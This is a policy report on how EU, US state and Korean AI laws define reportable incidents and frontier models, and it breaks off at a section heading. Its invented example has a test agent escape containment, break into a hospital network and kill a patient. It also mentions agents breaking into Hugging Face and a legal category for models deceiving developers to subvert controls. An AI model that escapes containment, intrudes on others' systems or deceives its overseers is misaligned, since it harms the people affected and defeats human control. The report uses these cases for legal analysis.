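# How AI rules define incidents, serious harm and frontier models, and where the definitions conflict

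## Why does a rule's reach depend on its definitions?

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. Such reporting is new in AI but long established in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Developers of the most capable models first came under a binding duty to report in the European Union in August 2025, then in California in January 2026. New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027. There are also looser texts: pledges that companies signed at a summit, safety policies that they write for themselves, and definitions from bodies such as the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that issues policy guidance.

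The terms "incident", "serious harm" and "frontier model" mean different things in different AI rules. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the EU, California and New York laws and finds that none of them defines "incident" on its own. Each law instead requires reports of a narrower event, called a "serious incident" in the EU and a "critical safety incident" in the two states. These definitions determine which events must be reported to an authority. This became a practical matter in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

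### A reporting duty is a chain of tests

A company must report an event only if the event passes six tests: the rule covers the model, the rule covers the company, the event is one of the listed kinds, the harm is grave enough, the model caused the harm, and the reporting period has started. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains all six, and an invented case illustrates them.

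Suppose a company called Alder trains a very large general-purpose model and tests it overnight as an agent, a program that pursues a task by itself over many steps. The agent gets out of its test environment, enters a hospital's network and shuts down the pumps that dose patients' drugs. One patient dies. Alder's engineers read the logs in the morning and see what happened. Alder now has 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and if lives are still in imminent danger it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Now change one fact at a time:

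1. The model's training took 9 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's line is 10^26. The model falls outside the act, which at most encourages a report.
2. Alder did not train the model but licensed it from another company. Only a company that trains such models owes a report, so the duty lies with the other company, which may never hear of the death.
3. The agent never escaped. A hospital technician asked it to set the doses and it set them wrong. A fatal mistake by a model that is still under its user's control is not on California's list.
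4. A nurse notices and doses the patients by hand. Nobody is hurt, and the act covers a loss of control only where death or bodily injury follows.
5. The patient was dying of something else and the pumps made no difference. The loss of control then caused no death.
6. Nobody at Alder reads the logs. The 15 days run from discovery, and Alder discovers nothing.

Alder owes no report in any of these variants, and in four of them the agent has still killed someone.

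An event has to pass every test, so loosening one test often achieves less than it seems to. California could cut its compute threshold to a tenth of its current level and would still receive no report of the fourth variant, because it fails the harm test. Likewise, a broader list of reportable events would not bring in reports about models below the threshold.

Not every listed event has to pass all six. One item on California's list, a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe but no injury. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this clause determines whether a developer has to report anything before harm occurs. A September 2025 legislative analysis from the California State Assembly records an amendment that narrowed certain categories to events that "actually result in harm".

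The last test is the clock, and its wording determines when the time to report starts running. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Alder could not delay the deadline there by calling its findings preliminary. It could still avoid starting the clock by not searching its logs, since neither state's reporting clause requires it to.

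A duty can also apply to a company that faces no penalty for breaking it. California requires a report from any company that trains a frontier model, but its penalty clause applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Alder had $300 million in annual revenue, it would break the law by not reporting but face no fine under that clause. New York and Illinois drafted their penalty clauses the same way.

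### Training compute, near misses and internal use

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers often estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the line that the three American states use. The states also count the computing that goes into later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its most capable category at 10^25, a tenth of that. Compute is a stand-in for capability, and a rough one. Its appeal to legislators is that a developer can work it out before training begins, when nobody can yet say how dangerous the model will be.

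A near miss is an event that could have caused the harm a rule names but did not, as when the nurse caught the pumps in time. Definitions differ on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes them, but Sidhu and colleagues read the OECD's definition and the EU's definition of "serious incident" as covering only harm that has happened.

Internal use means a developer's own use of a model, including testing, before release or without any release. Alder's overnight test was internal use. In the three states, the reporting form must include whether the incident was associated with internal use, so the reporting duty covers models that no customer has used. By contrast, Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 of the EU's AI Act applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU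 market, so it is much harder to determine whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

### Which texts bind, and who enforces them

Only statutes, such as the EU AI Act, are binding on their own. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate reporting duties in the Act. Under Article 73, companies report incidents with "high-risk" systems (those in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices) to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved some Article 73 reports to the AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office will receive these reports when the same company or corporate group makes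 both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

The Omnibus also shows how a definition can suspend a duty set out elsewhere in the law. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Those duties had applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For high-risk systems, it postponed the obligations in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a later chapter, and the Commission had earlier announced that it would apply from August 2026. But section 1 of chapter III contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, there are probably no high-risk systems for Article 73 to apply to, whatever its own start date.

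In the American states, the attorney general enforces the reporting duty by suing for a civil penalty. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* raise the cap to $3 million for repeat violations, and both bar private lawsuits under the act.

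The three state laws are closely related. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces SB 53 to SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. New York then rewrote its own act to make it more like California's, though *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) still counts the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure. Illinois borrowed from both and added mandatory outside audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first in any state.

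Voluntary commitments have no enforcer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for unacceptable risk, but a company that breaks this promise loses only reputation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its binding duties. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) ties the Commission's November 2025 template to both the binding Article 55 and the Code's ninth commitment.

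Company frameworks began as uneven, voluntary documents. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded that OpenAI had formal response plans with protocols for AI safety incidents. For Google DeepMind's framework for reporting serious incidents, it recorded "No information found". SB 53 has since given these documents some legal weight. It requires large developers in California to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to comply with it. Each company still chooses its own risk thresholds, but it can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework.

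Standards and reference definitions, including the OECD's, bind nobody until a law or contract adopts them. The Omnibus, the European Union regulation amending the AI Act, gives some standards legal effect. It requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems, and a company that follows these standards can gain a presumption of conformity with the Act.

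| Text | Date | Legal status | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted 2024, amended July 2026 | Binding; AI Office and national authorities | General-purpose models: 2 August 2025. High-risk systems: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act | On signature |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Binding; attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
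| New York RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026 | Binding; attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Binding; attorney general | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary; no enforcer | On signature |
| OECD definitions | 2024; reporting framework 2025 | Reference only | Not applicable |

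As of early December 2026, then, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force.

### What incident reporting is for

How broad a definition should be depends on what the reports are for. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims of Article 73 as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. These aims call for definitions of different breadth.

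An authority that wants to act before people die needs a definition of "incident" wide enough to cover cases like the agent that got into the hospital and hurt nobody. A wide definition also brings in more unimportant reports, which someone has to sort through. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where people must check large volumes of automated alerts. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

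Learning needs breadth as well, but above all it needs a definition that stays the same from year to year and place to place. Mengesha and colleagues explain why a bare count of incidents says little: it mixes the readiness to report, the amount of use, and the harm per unit of use. As a rough formula,

reports ≈ readiness to report × use × harm per use

Incident reports can triple in a year because the definition changed, even if AI systems are as safe as before. The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries each covered many cases, including one that drew on an OpenAI statement about its users, so the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.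 The rise is sixfold if each entry counts as one incident, and more than five-thousandfold if each harm does.

Restricted access to the reports also limits learning. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. In the EU, Mengesha and colleagues find no requirement to combine the two streams of reports or publish them.

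Accountability favours a narrow, precise definition. A state that fines a company for not reporting has to show that the company could have known it had to report, and a death is far easier to prove in court than an increased risk of one. SB 53 reflects this concern. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to who and what the act covers, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria suit a rule that carries fines, but they do little to help a regulator learn about strange behaviour that doesn't yet fit any category.

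SB 53's stated purpose is mostly early warning and learning. Its findings refer to informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks", and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes the law's aim as generating evidence for later policy. The law's list of reportable events fits accountability better, since three of the four items require that harm has already happened. California may therefore receive very few reports, and a low count would be weak evidence that little is going wrong.

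## Which models count as frontier models?

The EU AI Act presumes that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, belongs to its most capable category of models. The same model is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, because its training compute is above the EU threshold but below the one those states use.

### The American state laws

In California, a frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would not qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

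The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification by the developer. (In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model towards those that scored well.) The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly adopted almost the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

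The state laws still differ in a few ways. New York's act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. California's has no such limit, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that New York's act may therefore be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge over interstate commerce. California and Illinois also encourage developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* notes that New York does not.

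### The European Union

The AI Act has two compute thresholds, one for each of two categories of model. The lower category is the general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines as a model that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add an indicative test, which is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large data set takes roughly that many operations. A speech-transcription model above the threshold still doesn't count, because transcription is a single task.

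Incident reporting starts only with the upper category, general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways in:

- The model has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes these once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.
- The Commission designates the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

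Designation requires no minimum compute. The July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, base it on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, benchmark results and reach. The annex presumes that a model has a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

A provider can also contest the presumption. Under Article 52, it has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model's training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations, or after it learns that this will happen. In the notification, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model still counts as a model with systemic risk.

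The European compute threshold only shifts the burden of proof, whereas the American one is conclusive. A developer in California cannot exempt a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations by showing that it is harmless, and California cannot require a report about a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

### South Korea and the Seoul commitments

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the training compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The Korean test is narrower than the American one because the decree also requires that the system use state-of-the-art technology and pose a widespread and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

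Probably no Korean company has met even the compute condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers only places where, according to published outside estimates, no locally based developer had trained a model at California's compute threshold by 30 July 2026. These include Korea, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and India. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada came closest.

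The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. They set no numerical threshold. The EU does, but the European Commission explains its 10^25 threshold with the same idea, as a way to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far.

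A relative test like this never needs updating, but it is hard to apply to a particular model because it isn't clear how close to the best model counts as a match, or on which benchmarks. It also excludes older models that a fixed compute threshold would still include. A model that led the field in 2024 doesn't match the best models of 2026, though it can do as much damage as when it was released.

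| Text | Term | Compute test | Other conditions or routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Frontier model | More than 10^26 | Must be a foundation model |
| EU AI Act, lower category | General-purpose AI model | More than 10^23 (indicative) | Must show significant generality |
| EU AI Act, upper category | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 (presumption) | Commission can designate; provider can rebut |
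| South Korea | AI system with safety duties | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology and serious, widespread risk |
| Seoul commitments | Frontier AI | None | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models |

### Working out a model's training compute

The 6 in the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D comes from what happens to each training token. Running the token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, or 4 more. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

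C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the EU threshold and 38% of the American one. A model of this size would cross the EU threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion.

N should include only the parameters that process each token, and for many recent models these are a small part of the total. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

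C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the compute at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, and less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks. The Act therefore presumes systemic risk for Llama but not for DeepSeek-V3, which looks like the stronger model.

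Reinforcement learning can carry a model over a line that it had stayed under. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters, all of them active, on 30 trillion tokens. This takes 9 × 10^25 operations, so the model isn't yet a frontier model in the American states. The developer then has the model write 3 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and trains it on them:

- Training on the attempts costs 6 operations per parameter per token, or 0.9 × 10^25. The total is now 9.9 × 10^25, still under the line.
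- Writing the attempts costs 2 operations per parameter per token, or another 0.3 × 10^25. The total is now 1.02 × 10^26, over the line.

Whether this is a frontier model depends on whether the computing used to write the attempts counts. The state definitions include "computing for" reinforcement learning, without further detail. The natural reading includes writing the attempts, since this kind of training can't happen without it, but a developer so close to the line could dispute that. The AI Act is clearer, because a recital counts computation for all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including generating synthetic data.

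Under the EU's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

### What compute misses

One problem with using compute as a proxy for capability is that better methods produce the same capability with less compute, as DeepSeek-V3 illustrates. Article 51 allows for this by listing algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as reasons to revise the thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because they bring dangerous capabilities to models below it, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can cross it, including some that are well behind the leaders.

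The right adjustment depends on whether the rule is meant to identify dangerous models or leading ones. This distinction hardly mattered in early 2023, because only the leading models could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. SB 53's findings favour targeting the leading models, and refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But they also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law.

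Distillation is a second problem, because a small model trained on a large one's outputs can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's act at one point covered such models, and National Law Review described it as including those made by "knowledge distillation", but the final text has no such clause. California's and Illinois's laws don't have one either. In the EU, the recital on synthetic data probably adds the compute used to generate the large model's outputs to the small model's total. It would leave out the compute used to train the large model, which is usually far greater.

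The third gap is compute that a model uses while answering. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, credit both this compute and training after the initial run with significant gains on complex problems. The American and EU thresholds count the additional training, at least when the developer does it, but not the compute used while answering. A model can therefore become much more capable without changing legal category when its user lets it work for ten hours instead of ten seconds. Tools and permissions have a similar effect, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh include both among the things that move the frontier. This gap seems especially awkward for incident reporting, since an agent that runs for a long time and has access to other people's systems has more opportunities to cause an incident than a chatbot built on the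 same model.

### Why legislators use compute anyway

The main argument for using compute to decide who has to comply is that the alternatives are worse. Compute does well on two of SB 53's criteria for revised definitions, because a compute threshold is simple and developers can tell early whether they meet it. A developer has to plan its compute budget anyway, and can compare it with the threshold in a few minutes.

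Developers can test a model's capabilities only after training it, and the results depend on which benchmarks the tester picks and how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities. A developer that wants to avoid the rule therefore has a reason to put less effort into testing.

Schwab and colleagues could place Mistral and Cohere below the American threshold of 10^26 operations from published estimates, without access to either company's records. Such outside checks are unreliable near the threshold, because developers often keep parameter and token counts secret and an outside estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. An error of that size doesn't matter for DeepSeek-V3, which is about 30 times below the threshold, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a model with an estimated 8 × 10^25 operations was above or below it.

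Training compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold excludes most small developers without a separate exemption. The European Commission estimates that training a model with 10^25 floating-point operations costs tens of millions of euros. The state laws add a revenue test, but only for the heavier duties on large developers.

These arguments support using compute as a first filter, but they do little to support using it as the only test, as the state laws do when deciding whether a foundation model is a frontier model. The EU combines a presumption with a designation power and a right to rebut, which seems better suited to a proxy with known errors. But the provider of a capable model below the threshold has no duty to report under Article 55 until the Commission notices the model and designates it.

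### How many models are above the lines?

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10^26 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 3 was probably one of them. Both counts are surely higher now.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. If that is about right, the American threshold of 10^26 will by then cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier. Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date, which captured a much steadier number of models, around 14 to 16 a year. But under that rule, a developer's status would depend on a competitor's training run, which the competitor may not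 have disclosed.

### Proposals to replace or supplement compute

The most developed alternative regulates companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes covering developers based on characteristics such as their total spending on AI research and development. A spending test would largely avoid the problems with distillation and reinforcement learning, because it counts spending on all of a company's models together. But it would miss a small company with an efficient and dangerous model, as a compute threshold would. New York's original bill used a spending test, but the governor's amendments replaced it with California's definitions.

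An expert group wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) at the governor's request, and SB 53 cites it in its findings. The report was sceptical of generic company-level thresholds. It described training compute as the most attractive cost-based measure, but recommended that legislators combine it with other metrics for most purposes.

Others define the frontier by capability alone. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh do so explicitly, with no fixed threshold for parameters or compute. Their contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. A capability definition works in a report because no company's duties depend on it, so its use there is weak evidence that it would work in a statute. Schwab and colleagues find that, across twenty jurisdictions, definitions of general-purpose AI are likewise concentrated in guidance and strategy documents, while three-quarters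 of the binding instruments have none.

### Who can change the thresholds?

The European Commission has the most direct power to change the thresholds. Article 51 requires it to amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this without a new law, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, although the European Parliament and the Council can object. It can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators, which would let it give capability tests more weight while leaving the 10^25 threshold in place. In South Korea, the government can change the threshold by amending its decree.

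In the American states, only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The statute uses "shall" for the resulting recommendations, although Gluck's comparison describes them as optional. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and align with a federal definition as far as this fits the act's purposes.

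New York's new office can write rules to implement the act, and those rules might cover how developers should count reinforcement learning. The act doesn't expressly let the office change the threshold, but the office can recommend changes in its annual reports from 2028. Illinois's agency can recommend changes in the same way from 2029.

The Digital Omnibus amendments left the EU figure at 10^25, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI used the American figure, 10^26, for a federal reporting duty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the three states then adopted the same number. California's review will be the first required by any of the three state laws.

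## Which developers are covered, and does an unreleased model count?

In California, any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but companies with large revenues have more duties. Under the EU AI Act, a developer of any size can count as the provider of a general-purpose model. The Act's duties apply to whoever places the model on the European market, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover a model that its developer never releases.

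### Revenue and spending tests

California counts a frontier developer as large if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A corporate group therefore can't avoid the test by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. But investment isn't revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has no product yet falls below the threshold.

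The spending test in New York's original June 2025 bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models and made those models available to New York residents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

That test might have added little to the compute threshold. Suppose a company trains on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and rents them at $2 an hour:

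10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $140 million

On these assumptions, a developer exceeds the spending threshold with its first frontier model. If each operation cost half as much, the developer would exceed it with its second.

California's revenue test and the June 2025 bill's spending test classify different companies as large. A laboratory that spends $400 million on training and has $50 million in revenue was large under the bill but isn't under California's law. A software company with $5 billion in revenue that trains one frontier model for $70 million is large only under California's law.

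The final New York text uses California's $500 million threshold instead. Gluck notes that, unlike California's law, it also exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. The exemption probably matters little for now, because few universities could pay for a training run of this size.

The final text of New York's law no longer requires that the state's residents be able to use the model. It requires only some development, deployment or operation in the state, so almost any widely released model would meet this requirement. An unreleased model might not meet it if, for example, a company trains the model in Texas and only its staff in San Francisco use it. That model has no obvious connection to New York, though California's law would still cover it.

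### Which duties fall on every frontier developer?

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents, but most of the duties to plan for and assess catastrophic risk apply only to large developers.

| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | From the start of training |
| Publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts | Every frontier developer | At or before deployment |
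| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers (California only) | Every frontier developer | At all times |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large developers | At all times, with a yearly review |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report | Large developers | At or before deployment |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large developers | Every three months in California |
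| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York only) | Large developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model |

New York's disclosure requirement applies earliest of these duties, because a large developer needs a current statement before it can develop a frontier model. The statement lists the company's main owners, including anyone who has held at least 5% of a privately held developer in the past five years. The company must renew it every two years and faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one.

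### Unreleased models in the American states

Under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, intending to use enough compute to pass the threshold, even if it never releases the model. Suppose Alder, the invented company from the hospital example, starts such a run in January, uses the model internally from June and then abandons it. Alder is a frontier developer throughout. If the model escaped during a test in July and killed someone, Alder would have to report the incident.

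Alder would never have owed a transparency report, because that duty starts at deployment. The laws define deployment as making the model available to a third party for any purpose other than developing or evaluating it. Alder could therefore have given an outside testing firm access to the model without deploying it.

Zhang Ying similarly writes in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When unreleased AI models enter the law's view", 2026) that Illinois names development itself as a trigger, but that both California and Illinois require the core disclosures only at deployment. Before then, the states control what happens inside a company only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and, in Illinois, yearly outside audits.

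It is less clear whether a partly trained model counts. A model that has used 6 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 operations is arguably not a frontier model yet. But the definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has begun training "a frontier model", which implies that a model can be one before its training is complete. This second reading seems better, since the words about beginning to train would otherwise add very little to the definition.

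### Who is a provider in the EU?

Article 3(3) of the AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. The provider can be a company, a public authority or an individual, based anywhere, and doesn't have to charge for the model. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the EU market.

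"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists the Commission's examples, which include an API (which lets other programs use the model), a web interface, a download, and installation on a customer's own computers. Another example, which involves no outside user, is using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

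A model released only outside the EU still counts as placed on the EU market if another company builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The original developer is then the provider, unless it had explicitly excluded use in the EU, in which case the provider is the company that built the system. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* therefore advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to write that exclusion into their contracts.

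### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) stresses that the Commission's one-third-of-compute test is only indicative, so a smaller modification could also be significant.

The modifier's documentation duties cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The modifier then takes on the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk, including reporting serious incidents.

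Many modifiers can't know the original compute, because developers often keep it secret. The guidelines then use a third of the relevant EU threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the original developer used 6 × 10^26. A modifier who knew this could use up to 2 × 10^26 without becoming a provider, while one who didn't know and couldn't estimate it would become a provider at about a sixtieth of that.

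Orrick points out that the guidelines also don't specify whether successive modifications are counted together. Four rounds of fine-tuning, each using 10% of the original compute, would add up to more than a third, although each round alone is well below that.

The American states use a different test, which appears to require that the company itself use, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that uses 6 × 10^25 operations to modify a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 to train has used 40% of the original compute, so it becomes a provider in the EU but not a frontier developer in California. In New York, the governor's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, assumes that the original developer may still report incidents after an unaffiliated company has modified its model. The developer can then describe the limits of what it knows.

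### The argument that an unreleased model is outside the EU Act

The case for exclusion starts from the scope of the Act and works through its definitions:

1. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market.
2. Article 3(3) makes a company a provider of a model only if it places that model on the market.
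3. Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model any model in use for research, development or prototyping before market placement.
4. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service.
5. Recital 97 states that the duties on models should apply once a model is on the market. It adds that they should not apply to a company's own model in purely internal processes that are inessential to any product or service for others and leave people's rights unaffected.

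A model that its developer is only testing would therefore have no provider in the legal sense, and nobody would have to report its incidents under Article 55.

Zhang Ying says the definitions do not cover a research model that a company never meant to release, but concedes that there is real room for interpretation. Weil says the Act generally does not apply to purely internal use, subject to the two conditions in recital 97.

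A developer that relies on an internal model to build its commercial products might struggle to argue that the model is not essential to those products. It is less clear whether an accident could satisfy the condition about people's rights. A test model that breaks into a European hospital's records affects the patients' rights, but the Commission's example concerns a process that affects people, and the break-in was not part of what the developer was using the model for.

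### The argument from the model's lifecycle

Supporters of a wider reading can point to duties that would make little sense if the rules applied only from release. For example, the duty to notify the European Commission under Article 52 can start before a model passes the EU threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask providers to estimate a model's compute before its main training run begins, when there is no model to sell, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold.

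Under Recital 114, providers should likewise manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. The guidelines define that lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main training stage that gives a model its general abilities. Similarly, under Measure 4.2 of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories promise to continue a model's development or use only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

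This argument is strong for a model intended for the European market but weaker for one that will never be placed on it, because these duties all fall on a "provider", and the definition of a provider still requires market placement. The Code doesn't fill this gap, because if the Act doesn't apply to a model, breaking a commitment in the Code about that model has no obvious consequence under the Act.

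The guidelines may still cover some models that a company never releases. They treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, both before and after release. Suppose Alder sells a chatbot in the EU and keeps a research version built from the same pre-training run. Under the Commission's approach, the two are probably one model, so Alder's duties for the chatbot extend to the research version. Alder could object that the guidelines mean successive stages of a model, not parallel branches. If the research version came from a separate pre-training run, the two would not count as one model on this basis.

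### The argument that internal use counts as market placement

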